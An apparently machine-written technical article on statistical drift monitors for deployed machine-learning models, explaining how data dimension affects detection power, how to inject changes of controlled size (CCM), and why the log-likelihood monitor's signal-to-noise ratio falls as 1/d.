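# Detecting distribution shift in high-dimensional data, and what dimension costs when monitoring deployed models

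## What a drift monitor does and what is meant by the curse of dimensionality

A drift monitor is a statistical procedure that checks whether the inputs to a machine-learning model have changed since its release. It compares a sample of current inputs with a sample of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two appear to come from different distributions, meaning that some kinds of input have become more or less common. Such changes matter because a model learns from past data and can lose accuracy when new data differ. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read chest X-rays may replace its scanner or begin to serve an older population, and the model will continue to produce diagnoses with no outward sign that anything has changed.

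An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is one observation with a million coordinates. The number of coordinates in each observation is its dimension, d. Many statistical tasks become harder as d grows. Detecting drift is one of them, but how much harder it becomes depends heavily on the kind of monitor.

### Why operators monitor, and what NIST reports about drift

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, AI 800-4), a survey that gives three reasons for measuring AI systems after release. Operators need to check that a system works reliably in real use, track unforeseen outputs and drift, and find unexpected consequences of using it in new or changing settings. Tests before release cannot replace this monitoring because they mostly take place under controlled conditions.

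The survey draws on 87 papers and on three workshops, which about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended. It lists "detecting performance degradation and drift" among the barriers to checking that a system still works as intended, and NIST's *New Report*, the web announcement of the survey, includes this barrier in its highlights. The only evidence for the entry is one quoted sentence and two questions from workshop participants, one of which was how to detect when a model becomes stale. The entry contains no error rates or sample sizes and does not mention dimension.

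The quoted sentence comes from Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a position paper about predictive clinical models. It excludes large language models, whereas Rao and colleagues consider their own findings particularly relevant to generative systems. Elsewhere in the paper, Dolin and colleagues write that a test in high-dimensional settings needs larger samples and can lose power, but they do not say at what rate. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

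### The reference sample, the recent window and the test

Suppose the operator logs every input as a list of d numbers. Inputs from a period when the model worked well form the reference sample, and the latest n inputs form the recent window. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, models this as a sequence of observations that follow one distribution, P, up to an unknown moment and another, Q, after it. If nothing has changed, P and Q are the same. The monitor has to determine from the data alone whether they differ.

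The usual tool is a two-sample test. It reduces both samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be large when the samples differ. The test raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and power is the probability of an alarm when a given change has happened.

A one-dimensional example shows the tradeoff between avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes. The monitored quantity is the average brightness of an X-ray, rescaled so that in the reference period it follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator averages this value over the latest 25 images. If nothing has changed, the result has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so an alarm threshold of 0.33 gives a false-alarm probability of 5% per window. If a new scanner raises the mean brightness by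 half a standard deviation, the 25-image average exceeds the threshold about 80% of the time, which is the monitor's power against that change. With 10 images, and a threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%, the power drops to about 47%.

The threshold in this example came from a formula, but there is often no formula for real data in many dimensions. The operator can instead use a permutation test, as described in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014). The operator pools the reference sample and the window, shuffles the pool, splits it at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the statistic again. After many repetitions, the operator sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffled statistics exceed. If nothing has changed and the observations are independent, the real split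 is equivalent to another random split, so the false-alarm probability stays at about 5% whatever d is. As d grows, the monitor can miss more changes without necessarily raising more false alarms, and the operator will have no record of the missed changes.

### Density, log-likelihood and KL divergence

A density is a curve whose height at x gives the relative frequency of values near x. The density of the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is exp(−x²/2)/√(2π). Its height is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.054 at x = 2, so values near 0 occur about seven times as often as values near 2.

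The log-likelihood of an observation is the natural logarithm of the density that a model of the reference data assigns to it. In the brightness example, it is −0.92 at x = 0 and −2.92 at x = 2. A low value means that the input would have been unusual in the reference period. The log-likelihood is a single number however many coordinates the input has, which makes it attractive for monitoring. The operator computes it for every input and compares the values in the recent window with those in the reference sample. In the same example, a rise of one standard deviation in the mean lowers the average log-likelihood from −1.42 to −1.92. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* that, for Gaussian data and a change of fixed size, the method's signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates.

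We can define "a change of fixed size" using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. It is the average, over observations from the old distribution, of their log-density under the old distribution minus their log-density under the new one. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by δ, it equals δ²/2, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

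The divergence can depend on which distribution comes first. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the divergence is 0.32 when averaged over old observations and 0.81 when averaged over new ones. The symmetric KL divergence, sKL, is the sum of the two, about 1.13. For the shift of one standard deviation, sKL is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the size of change that Alippi and colleagues used in their experiments. They justify the measure by Stein's lemma, under which the KL divergence limits the power a test can reach.

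### Changes that the inputs do not show

A monitor that checks only inputs can detect only some of the ways a model goes out of date. Dolin and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers stays the same, from concept drift, in which that relation changes and the inputs do not. A hospital that begins to see older patients has covariate shift. Concept drift occurs if new medical guidelines change which patients count as having a disease, so that the same X-rays have different correct answers. In label shift, some answers become more common, as flu does in winter, and the mix of inputs usually changes too.

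An input monitor cannot detect pure concept drift, however much data it has. Song proves more generally that if the quantities a test uses have the same distribution before and after a change, the test's power against that change is no higher than its false-alarm probability. To detect concept drift, an operator needs correct answers for recent inputs, but Dolin and colleagues note that these often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. This is the main argument for monitoring inputs, even though inputs can also shift without reducing the model's accuracy.

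### Three costs under one name

*The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes the preface to a 1956 technical report in which Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, wrote of "the curse of dimensionality". Bellman was concerned with searching a grid for its best point. With ten points along each axis, there are 10¹⁰ points to try in ten dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. People now use the phrase for almost anything that gets worse as the dimension d grows, and in drift detection it covers at least three very different rates of worsening.

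The exponential rate applies when a monitor must be able to catch any difference between two smooth densities. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) illustrates why with a simple example. Inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a change affects only the inner cube where every coordinate lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The inner cube has a volume of 2⁻ᵈ, which is about one millionth when d = 20. A window of 1,000 inputs will then almost certainly contain none from the inner cube, and no test can detect a change in a region from which it has no data.

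Their main theorem also covers changes too large to dismiss as affecting only one input in a million. It fixes the size ε of the difference between the densities (the square root of the integrated squared difference) and gives the number of observations the best possible test needs in the worst case. For densities with a bounded slope in d dimensions, that number is of the order of (1/ε)^(2 + d/2). Ignoring constants that depend on d, ε = 0.1 requires ten million observations at d = 10 and a trillion at d = 20.

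Detecting a shift in the mean of Gaussian data takes far fewer observations. The natural statistic is the squared distance between the average of the reference sample and the average of the window, which is a sum of d squared differences. Every coordinate adds noise to this sum, including those that have not shifted. This noise grows as √d, so a shift is detectable only if it adds more than some multiple of √d to the sum. Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, cite a matching lower bound, which shows that no test can improve on √d by more than a constant factor when the shift may involve many coordinates. Detecting a shift of a given length therefore takes about ten times as many observations when there are a hundred times as many coordinates.

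This effect of dimension is polynomial, meaning that it grows as a power of d, though the exponent need not be one half. The signal-to-noise ratio of the log-likelihood also changes polynomially, falling as 1/d. Reddi and colleagues found in simulations that tests based on similarities or distances between pairs of observations also lose statistical power polynomially as d grows, when the KL divergence stays fixed.

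If the mean shifts in only one of d coordinates, and the operator does not know which, the number of observations needed to detect the shift grows as 1 + log d, according to a result cited by Liu and colleagues. The monitor can examine each coordinate separately and raise an alarm on the largest difference. Its threshold must then allow for the largest of d pure-noise values, but that value grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log d), from about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 coordinates to 4.3 for 10,000.

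The table below shows how much more data each case needs as d rises from 10, with the size of the change fixed and constants ignored. Size means ε in the first row and the length of the mean shift in the other two, so the table compares growth rates and doesn't show which change is easier to detect at d = 10.

| What may change | Observations needed grow as | From d = 10 to 20 | From d = 10 to 100 |
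|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, between densities with bounded slope (ε = 0.1) | (1/ε)^(2 + d/2) | 100,000 times | 10⁴⁵ times |
| The mean, in many coordinates | √d | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| The mean, in one unknown coordinate | 1 + log d | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The warning that high-dimensional tests need larger samples is true of every row, so an engineer learns very little from it. It is more useful to know which of these problems affect each kind of monitor. This depends on the changes the monitor has to catch, its statistic, and the form in which the data enter the test.

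### Recorded coordinates and directions of variation

The d that matters may also be much smaller than the number of recorded coordinates. A log that records each patient's height in both centimetres and inches has two coordinates, but patients can differ in only one direction. Images are redundant in the same way on a larger scale, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and random pixel values almost never look like a photograph. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of popular image datasets, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong in the dataset. They found that it was very low relative to the number of pixels.

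Low intrinsic dimension can reduce the number of observations needed, even when that number grows exponentially with dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if the old and new distributions both lie on the same lower-dimensional surface, a test that counts observations in small boxes can attain the rate for the surface's dimension. A million-pixel image with ten directions of variation would then pose a ten-dimensional problem, which still requires around ten million observations for ε = 0.1. The result also assumes that the change keeps the inputs on the surface, whereas a scanner fault that adds random noise to every pixel would move them off it.

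## Decide which change to detect and how to measure its size

An engineer can test how the number of coordinates, d, affects a monitor by simulating a change at d = 1, 10 and 100 and plotting the monitor's power against d. But the change at d = 100 cannot be quite the same as the change at d = 1, because the engineer must decide whether and how the other 99 coordinates change. That decision largely determines whether power rises or falls with d.

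### Two ways to extend a shift to more dimensions

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) illustrate this with two Gaussian distributions that have independent coordinates with standard deviation 1. The old mean is at the origin. In one dimension the new mean is at 1, and in d dimensions it could be at (1, 0, ..., 0) or (1, 1, ..., 1). The KL divergence is half the squared length of the shift, so it stays at 0.5 if only one coordinate moves and grows as d/2 if all of them do, reaching 50 at d = 100.

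Earlier experiments on kernel tests, which compare observations through a similarity function, used both versions without explaining why. In one 2012 paper, Arthur Gretton and colleagues moved every coordinate (Reddi and colleagues confirmed this with them) and found that power changed only very slowly as dimension grew. In the appendix to another 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues moved one coordinate, and power dropped fast. Reddi and colleagues conclude that an experimenter can make power rise, stay level or fall with dimension by choosing how the change varies as dimension grows.

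The same reversal appears in a simulation in *Wasserstein and Convex Gaussian Approximations for Non-stationary Time Series of Diverging Dimensionality* (2025), which concerns tests on regression coefficients rather than drift. With 500 observations and between 5 and 25 coefficients, power rose with the number of coefficients when every coefficient differed from its assumed value by the same amount, and fell when only the first one did. The reversal occurred with a statistic based on the sum of squared deviations, one based on the largest deviation, and a combination of the two, so it comes from the choice of change rather than a peculiarity of one test.

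### The case for holding the divergence fixed

Reddi and colleagues propose that simulations keep the KL divergence constant as d grows, and call such changes "fair" alternatives. They use the divergence only to calibrate the experiment, so the monitor never has to estimate it.

Their argument rests on the performance of the best possible test. For a tester who knows both the old and the new distribution, the best statistic is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the log-density of an observation under the new distribution minus its log-density under the old one. By Stein's lemma, if the tester fixes the false-alarm probability, the probability of missing the change shrinks roughly as exp(−n × KL) for a large number of observations n. The dimension d does not appear in this expression, so at a constant KL divergence the ideal test is about equally good at every d.

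When a Gaussian mean shifts in a known direction, a tester can project every observation onto that direction and discard the other d − 1 directions, which contain no information about the change. This reduces the test to the one-dimensional brightness problem from the previous section, so 25 observations still give 80% power against a shift of half a standard deviation, even if d is one million.

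The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the same answer. It is the squared change in a statistic's mean, divided by the sum of its variances before and after. Let Δ be the length of the mean shift in standard deviations. The log-likelihood ratio's mean changes by Δ² and its variance is Δ² both before and after, so its SNR is Δ⁴/(2Δ²) = Δ²/2. For this kind of change, Δ² is also the symmetric KL divergence (sKL).

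If a monitor loses power while sKL stays constant, the loss comes from the monitor's choice of statistic or from its operator not knowing in advance what the change would look like, because the change itself has not become intrinsically harder to detect. An engineer comparing monitors wants to isolate this loss, and I think that is the best reason to hold sKL constant in a benchmark.

### What extra coordinates do to a real change

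The assumption that sKL stays constant as d grows is less convincing in a hospital. A new camera or scanner can alter every pixel at once, so an image with more pixels may contain more evidence of the replacement. Alippi and colleagues accept this, and cite an experiment by Zimek and colleagues in which outliers became easier to detect as d grew because each added coordinate carried more information about the difference.

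However, the magnitude does not grow when the added coordinates neither change nor depend on the ones that do, a case described in *Generating High-Dimensional Datastreams for Change Detection* (Carrera and Boracchi, 2017). For example, if a hospital adds 50 unrelated fields to its log and the fault is in the blood-pressure cuff, sKL is the same with or without the new fields.

Most coordinates in real data are correlated, so the answer also depends on the direction of the change. Suppose that every pixel has standard deviation 1 and every pair of pixels has correlation 0.5, because images differ in overall brightness. A new camera raises every pixel by an amount a. The squared shift length, measured relative to the existing variation in that direction, is Δ² = 2a²d/(d + 1). It equals a² for one pixel and stays below 2a² however many pixels there are, because the reference images already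 vary widely in overall brightness.

If the camera instead raises half the pixels by a and lowers the other half by a, then Δ² = 2a²d, which grows without limit as d increases. The pixels change by as much as before, but in a direction in which the reference images vary little. Liu and colleagues likewise found that equal correlation between coordinates can make a change easier or harder to detect, depending on how many coordinates it affects.

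When coordinates are completely redundant, sKL is not a useful measure of a change's size. In the earlier example, heights were logged in both centimetres and inches. If a software update adds a tenth of an inch to one column only, every new record contains a combination that never occurred before, and sKL is infinite. An ideal test would detect the update from one record, but few operators would consider the change infinitely large. sKL measures how easily a tester who knows both distributions can detect a change, which can differ greatly from how much the change matters to the model.

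An operator should therefore start with specific changes and estimate how sKL would grow with the number of monitored coordinates, d, for each one. If one sensor broke among independent sensors, sKL would stay constant as d increased. With a new scanner, sKL could grow in proportion to d or level off almost immediately.

### The square-root crossover

Between one changed coordinate and d changed coordinates there is a point at which extra dimensions stop hurting and start to help. Suppose that k of d independent coordinates each move by a standard deviations, so that Δ² = ka². The SNR of the log-likelihood is approximately Δ⁴/(4d) when d is large compared with Δ², as the next section derives. Substituting for Δ² gives

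SNR ≈ k²a⁴/(4d).

If k stays fixed, the SNR falls as 1/d. If k grows as √d, the SNR stays constant because k² grows as fast as d. If k grows faster than √d, detection becomes easier as d rises. In general, when k grows as d^β, the SNR scales as d^(2β − 1).

The table gives the number of recent observations needed for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate when the monitor averages the log-likelihood, the reference density is known exactly, and each affected coordinate moves by one standard deviation.

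| Coordinates that move | Window needed at d = 100 | Window needed at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,250 | about 124,000 |
| √d (10, then 100) | about 14 | about 13 |
| All d | 1 | 1 |

The same formula can help an operator decide whether to monitor more features. Because the SNR is proportional to sKL²/d, going from 100 to 400 features raises this monitor's SNR only if it more than doubles the sKL of the change in question, and lowers it if the added features contribute little.

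The crossover extends beyond the log-likelihood to the limit on what any test can detect. Liu and colleagues cite a result for comparing two Gaussian means that differ in k of d coordinates. With the number of observations fixed, the smallest squared shift length that any test can reliably detect grows as k log(ed/k²), where e ≈ 2.718, until k reaches about √d, and then stays on the order of √d. When the time of the change is also unknown, Liu and colleagues show that the crossover moves to k = √(d log log(8n)), where n is the length of the whole sequence. With a million observations, that is only about 1.7 times √d.

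Below the bend, the best test does far better than the log-likelihood. For one changed coordinate, the window in the table grows a hundredfold between d = 100 and d = 10,000. The number of observations the best possible test needs grows only as 1 + log d, so it less than doubles over the same range, ignoring constants. Choosing another statistic would therefore avoid most of the loss in the first row.

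Ghoshal, Banerjee and Ghosh (2025), in *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances*, find the same threshold using statistics based on the distances between pairs of observations. For independent coordinates and a fixed number of observations, their guarantee requires the squared length of the mean shift to grow faster than √d. They tested this on 50 observations, shifting the means of d^β coordinates by one standard deviation each after the 25th. As d increased, their methods found the correct change time in a larger share of runs when β was 0.6, but all the methods did poorly when β was 0.4.

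At their largest dimension, d = 1,024, these settings correspond to 64 and 16 changed coordinates, one above and one below √d = 32. The split was the same when the variance of the affected coordinates tripled and the mean did not change. Finding the exact time is stricter than raising an alarm, so the success rates are not directly comparable with power.

Ghoshal and colleagues made detection work in the β = 0.4 case by increasing the number of observations, n, to d + 50. Success then rose steadily with d. Their theory requires n to grow faster than d^0.4 × (log n)² in this case. By contrast, one of their main theorems shows that a fixed number of observations is enough for detection as d goes to infinity. It assumes that the squared mean shift, or the difference in total variance, grows at least in proportion to d, as in the (1, 1, ..., 1) convention. The theorem is consistent with the finding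 that power falls at constant KL divergence, because the two results concern different sequences of changes.

### Inject a change of known size

To test a monitor on its own data, an operator needs many examples of changes at known times, and archives seldom contain them. The usual substitute is to take a stable period and alter the second part of it. Carrera and Boracchi describe a procedure for doing this called Controlling Change Magnitude (CCM), which produces changes with a chosen sKL:

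1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities, to the stable data. Choose the number of components by cross-validation, that is, by how well mixtures fitted to part of the data predict the rest.
2. Draw a random rotation and a random direction in which to translate the data. Start with a translation of length 1 and keep doubling it until the sKL between the mixture and its moved copy exceeds the target.
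3. Shrink the rotation angles and the translation together by bisection. At each step, try the midpoint between a setting that gives too small an sKL and one that gives too large an sKL, and replace whichever of the two lies on the same side of the target. Stop when the sKL is within, say, 1% of the target.
4. Leave the observations before the chosen change time as they are, and apply the rotation and translation to those after it.

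No formula exists for the sKL between two mixtures, so the program draws samples from both and averages the differences in log-density. The search always succeeds for a Gaussian mixture because the sKL is zero at zero translation, varies continuously with the translation's length, and grows without limit as that length increases, so it must pass through the target. In the experiments, bisection took fewer than 20 steps.

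The rotation changes the correlations between coordinates, which a monitor that checks each coordinate separately can miss. In the first version of the procedure, Alippi and colleagues chose the rotation before adjusting the translation, whereas the later version adjusts both together. Both versions use the mixture only to measure the change. The altered observations are real ones that the program has rotated and translated, so they keep any irregularities that the mixture fails to describe.

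### Plot power against dimension

Alippi, Boracchi and Carrera (2016), in *CCM*, show how to use these injections to plot a test's power against the number of dimensions, d. They used the MiniBooNE data, which has 50 measurements for each of 93,108 particle-physics events. For every d from 1 to 50, they built 1,000 datasets, each from d randomly chosen measurements, and injected a change with sKL = 1 into each dataset. They then fitted a density to 200 × d unaltered observations and tested for a difference between the average log-likelihood of 200 observations before the change and that of 200 after it. The estimated power at each d is the share of the 1,000 datasets in which the test detects the change.

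Power fell as d rose. The training sample grew with d so that a poorly fitted density would not explain the whole decline. An operator who copies this design should also run it without injection to check that the false-alarm rate is the same at every d.

When the same experiment was run with two common kinds of uncontrolled injection, power rose with d instead of falling. Offset adds a standard deviation to every coordinate, and Swap exchanges two randomly chosen coordinates. With both, the injected changes became larger as d grew, so a reader who saw only these power curves would wrongly conclude that the log-likelihood benefits from extra dimensions.

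For independent Gaussian coordinates, Offset produces an sKL equal to d, which is 50 times the controlled value at d = 50. If the coordinates are correlated, the sKL of Swap can also grow with d, even though Swap always exchanges two coordinates, because the exchange changes how those two relate to all the others. The sKL also varied more between datasets at higher d, so two experiments with the same d and recipe could contain changes of very different sizes.

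A simple correction, dividing the offset by √d, keeps sKL at 1 when the coordinates are independent. When Carrera and Boracchi tried it on correlated Gaussian data and on MiniBooNE, sKL still rose with d. They attribute this to the correction ignoring correlations, which the mixture in CCM takes into account.

CCM's accuracy depends on how well its mixture fits the data. Carrera and Boracchi also built a version without a mixture, which estimates sKL from the distances between neighbouring observations. When they tested that version on Gaussian data with a target sKL of 1, the true sKL had already reached 2 at d = 4, even with 20,000 observations in each dataset. Fitting a mixture to a million pixels is also unrealistic, so for raw images the operator would have to inject the change into a smaller set of extracted features. Rotations and translations cannot change the overall spread of the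 data, and the procedure does not handle categorical data such as diagnosis codes.

Another limitation is that a random direction spreads the shift over all coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and the shift is a pure translation with sKL = 1 and d = 10,000, a typical coordinate moves by only 0.01 standard deviations. A monitor that checks for the largest change in any one coordinate will do badly on such an injection, though it might easily catch a broken sensor with the same sKL. To test for the broken sensor, the operator can skip the rotation, translate along that sensor's axis, and bisect on the length alone. The search still succeeds because the argument for it holds for any direction.

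It is sensible to test changes that affect different numbers of coordinates. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) classifies a change as sparse, moderate or dense according to whether the number of affected coordinates is well below, near or well above √d. Its simulations use 0.1√d, √d and 0.7d, which are 10, 100 and 7,000 when d is 10,000. These settings suit a comparison at one value of d. In a plot against d with a fixed shift per coordinate, however, the SNR of the log-likelihood would stay level for both 0.1√d and √d, because both grow in proportion to √d. To see the SNR fall as d grows, the operator should keep the smallest number of affected coordinates fixed, for instance at one.

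## Monitoring the average log-likelihood, and why its signal-to-noise ratio falls with dimension

Dimension still affects a monitor based on the log-likelihood, even though the log-likelihood reduces an observation with d coordinates to a single number. Every coordinate adds random variation to that number, including the coordinates that a change doesn't affect. If the size of the change stays fixed as d grows, this variation eventually hides the change.

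### How the monitor works

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a density, such as a Gaussian or a Gaussian mixture, to a sample of stable data.
2. Compute the logarithm of this density at each later observation. This is the observation's score.
3. Compare the scores in a reference window with those in the recent window, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

Any one-dimensional test works for the third step. Alippi and colleagues used a t-test, which compares the average scores, and the Lepage test, which combines two rank-based statistics to detect changes in the location or spread of the scores.

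The reference window should not contain the data used in step 1. A fitted density usually gives its training data higher scores than new data, so reusing that data could cause false alarms. If neither window contains training data and nothing has changed, their scores have the same distribution however badly the density fits. A poor fit can therefore reduce power without raising the false-alarm rate.

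The method is also popular because it accounts for correlation between coordinates. Suppose two measurements have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. A monitor that checks each measurement separately would rate (1, 1) and (1, −1) as equally typical, but the Gaussian density is about 13,000 times lower at (1, −1).

One well-known version is the semiparametric log-likelihood criterion (SPLL), which Kuncheva (2013) proposed in *Change Detection in Streaming Multivariate Data Using Likelihood Detectors*. It groups one window into clusters and averages the squared distance from each observation in the other window to the nearest cluster, relative to the spread within clusters. It then swaps the windows and keeps the larger average, according to *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026), a benchmark of drift detectors. With a single Gaussian cluster, this squared distance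 equals −2 times the log-likelihood, plus a constant.

### From signal-to-noise ratio to sample size

Let p be the density of the data before the change and q the density after it. Write E_p and var_p for the mean and variance over observations from p, and E_q and var_q for those over observations from q. In this notation, the signal-to-noise ratio of the log-likelihood is

SNR = (E_p[log p] − E_q[log p])² / (var_p[log p] + var_q[log p]).

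The score is log p in both cases, because the monitor continues to use the old density after the change.

This ratio determines how many observations a t-test needs. With n observations in each window, the difference between the two average scores has variance (var_p[log p] + var_q[log p])/n, so the expected difference is √(n × SNR) standard deviations. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm beyond 1.645 standard deviations. For 80% power, the expected difference has to exceed that threshold by another 0.842, which gives

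n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / SNR ≈ 6.18 / SNR.

Halving the SNR therefore doubles the number of observations needed in each window.

### Proof that the ratio falls at least as fast as 1/d

The theorem of Alippi and colleagues covers changes that rotate and translate a Gaussian distribution, so that q(x) = p(Rx + v), where R is a rotation (or reflection) and v is a fixed vector. The proof bounds the numerator of the SNR from above and the denominator from below.

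**The numerator.** In the same notation, the symmetric divergence is

sKL = E_p[log p − log q] + E_q[log q − log p].

Regrouping the four terms gives

sKL = (E_p[log p] − E_q[log p]) + (E_q[log q] − E_p[log q]).

The first bracket is the drop in the mean log-likelihood, which is the monitor's signal. For the second bracket, if X comes from q, then RX + v comes from p and log q(X) = log p(RX + v), so E_q[log q] = E_p[log p]. Substituting this into the second bracket gives E_p[log p − log q], the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one. This is never negative, so the drop is at most sKL.

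The same substitution shows that the drop equals the other KL divergence, which is averaged over new observations. The mean log-likelihood therefore can't rise after a rotation and translation, which justified the one-sided t-test in the experiments. This half of the proof doesn't require p to be Gaussian.

**The denominator.** For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

log p(x) = constant − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

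A change of coordinates turns the quadratic expression into z₁² + ... + z_d², where the z's are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2. Their sum, which follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, has mean d and variance 2d. Multiplying it by −½ multiplies the variance by ¼, so

var_p[log p] = d/2.

The variance after the change is not negative, so the denominator is at least d/2.

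**The result.** Putting the two limits together gives

SNR ≤ sKL² / (d/2) = 2 sKL² / d.

Alippi and colleagues call this decline *detectability loss*. The bound holds whether a change affects one coordinate or all of them, as long as sKL stays the same.

The variance of the Gaussian log-likelihood is d/2 for any invertible covariance matrix. The log-likelihood of a million-pixel image therefore has a standard deviation of √500,000, or about 707, even if the pixels are so redundant that nearly all the variation between images lies in ten directions. The log-likelihood divides the deviation along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so a direction in which images barely vary contributes as much noise as one in which they vary widely.

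*On the power of Wilks' U-test for MANOVA* (Das Gupta and Perlman, 1973) proves a similar loss for a classical test of differences between group means. The test's power strictly decreases with dimension when the means differ along only one direction.

### The exact ratio for a shift in the mean

A pure shift in the mean allows an exact calculation. Suppose the reference data have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shift adds a fixed vector of length Δ to every observation. The log-likelihood of an observation is then a constant minus half its squared length.

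Before the change, the squared length has mean d and variance 2d. After it, the mean is d + Δ² and the variance is 2d + 4Δ². The mean log-likelihood therefore falls by Δ²/2, while its variance rises from d/2 to d/2 + Δ². Substituting these values into the definition gives

SNR = (Δ²/2)² / (d + Δ²) = Δ⁴ / (4(d + Δ²)).

The formula also holds for correlated Gaussian data if Δ is the length of the shift, measured relative to the covariance. The table below applies it to a shift of one standard deviation, for which sKL = 1. The last column gives the number of observations needed in each window for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

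| Dimension d | Exact SNR | General bound 2 sKL²/d | Observations per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2 | about 50 |
| 10 | 0.0227 | 0.2 | about 270 |
| 100 | 0.00248 | 0.02 | about 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.002 | about 25,000 |

The previous section gave a window of about 1,250 observations for the same shift at d = 100, calculated as if the operator knew the reference mean of the log-likelihood exactly. Here the monitor estimates that mean from a second window of equal size, which doubles the variance of the comparison.

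The general bound has the right rate but exceeds the actual SNR by a factor of about eight when d is large. A factor of four arises because the mean log-likelihood drops by half of sKL rather than all of it, and the numerator squares the drop. The bound also ignores the variance after the change, which accounts for the remaining factor of two. An engineer who treated the bound as the actual SNR would choose windows of about 310 observations at d = 100, and the monitor would detect the shift only about 22% of the time.

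Detecting small shifts requires especially large windows. When d is much larger than Δ², the SNR is proportional to Δ⁴, so halving the length of the shift multiplies the required window size by about 16. At d = 100, a shift of half a standard deviation requires nearly 40,000 observations per window.

### Distributions other than the Gaussian

The argument extends to non-Gaussian data with independent coordinates. The log-density of an observation is then a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate, so its variance is the sum of their variances. Each of these variances is positive, as Alippi and colleagues point out, so the total rises with d and the upper bound on the SNR falls.

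The rate is 1/d if the coordinates have the same distribution or, more generally, if their contributions to the variance average at least some fixed positive amount. A Gaussian coordinate adds ½ to the variance, while a Laplace coordinate, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, adds 1, so the bound for d Laplace coordinates is half the Gaussian bound. In principle, the contributions could shrink so quickly from one coordinate to the next that their sum levels off, and the bound would then level off too.

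No comparable proof exists for Gaussian mixtures, because the variance of their log-likelihood has no general formula. Alippi and colleagues simulated mixtures of two equally weighted Gaussians, using 1,000 sets of 500 observations at each dimension. Computing a mixture's density directly can cause numerical errors when d is large, so they tried two common approximations. One uses only the component that gives the observation the highest density, and the other takes a weighted average of all the components' log-densities.

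The variance grew linearly with d under both approximations, but it was much larger for the weighted average, which adds noise by penalising an observation from one cluster for its distance from the other. The single best component is therefore the better choice for monitoring a mixture.

### Power in simulated Gaussian data

The theorem only limits the SNR of the average score, so detectability loss could matter little in practice. To check, Alippi and colleagues measured the power of complete tests on Gaussian data, doubling the dimension repeatedly from 1 to 128. At each dimension they ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen means and covariances. Each simulation compared 500 observations before a change of sKL = 1 with 500 after it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

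The power of both the t-test and the Lepage test fell substantially as d grew, even when the monitor used the true density. It fell further when the monitor estimated the density from 100 × d training observations, and further still when the training sample stayed at 100 observations. With only 100 observations, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse once d reaches 100, so the fitted Gaussian density is undefined without some correction.

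The Lepage test also responds to changes in the spread of the scores, which the SNR of the average doesn't measure. This extra sensitivity doesn't help because a mean shift raises the variance of the log-likelihood only from d/2 to d/2 + Δ², a relative increase of 2Δ²/d. For a shift of one standard deviation at d = 100, the variance rises by only 2%. As dimension grows, the evidence in the spread therefore shrinks even faster than the evidence in the mean.

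### Power in real data

Alippi and colleagues repeated the test on two real datasets. Wine contains 11 laboratory measurements for each of 3,258 highly rated white wines, and Particle is the 50-dimensional MiniBooNE physics data from the previous section. They modelled the data with a Gaussian mixture and used the same design as in that section's MiniBooNE experiment, but with windows of 500 observations instead of 200 and 5,000 repetitions at each dimension.

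Power fell steadily with d on both datasets, and had almost halved by about d = 10. The exact formula predicts a much slower decline. For a pure mean shift with Δ = 1 and windows of 500, it gives the t-test a power of 96% at d = 10, 47% at d = 50 and 25% at d = 128. The predicted power drops to 50% only at about d = 45.

If the t-test had a power of about 50% on the real data at d = 10, its SNR was near 0.0054, roughly a quarter of what the formula gives. The monitor had to estimate the density, and it approximated the log-likelihood of a mixture that may not have fitted well. The measurements may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would make the scores noisier. The experiment does not separate these causes, so the d ≈ 10 figure shows how badly this monitor can do in practice, but not how much of the loss the theorem explains.

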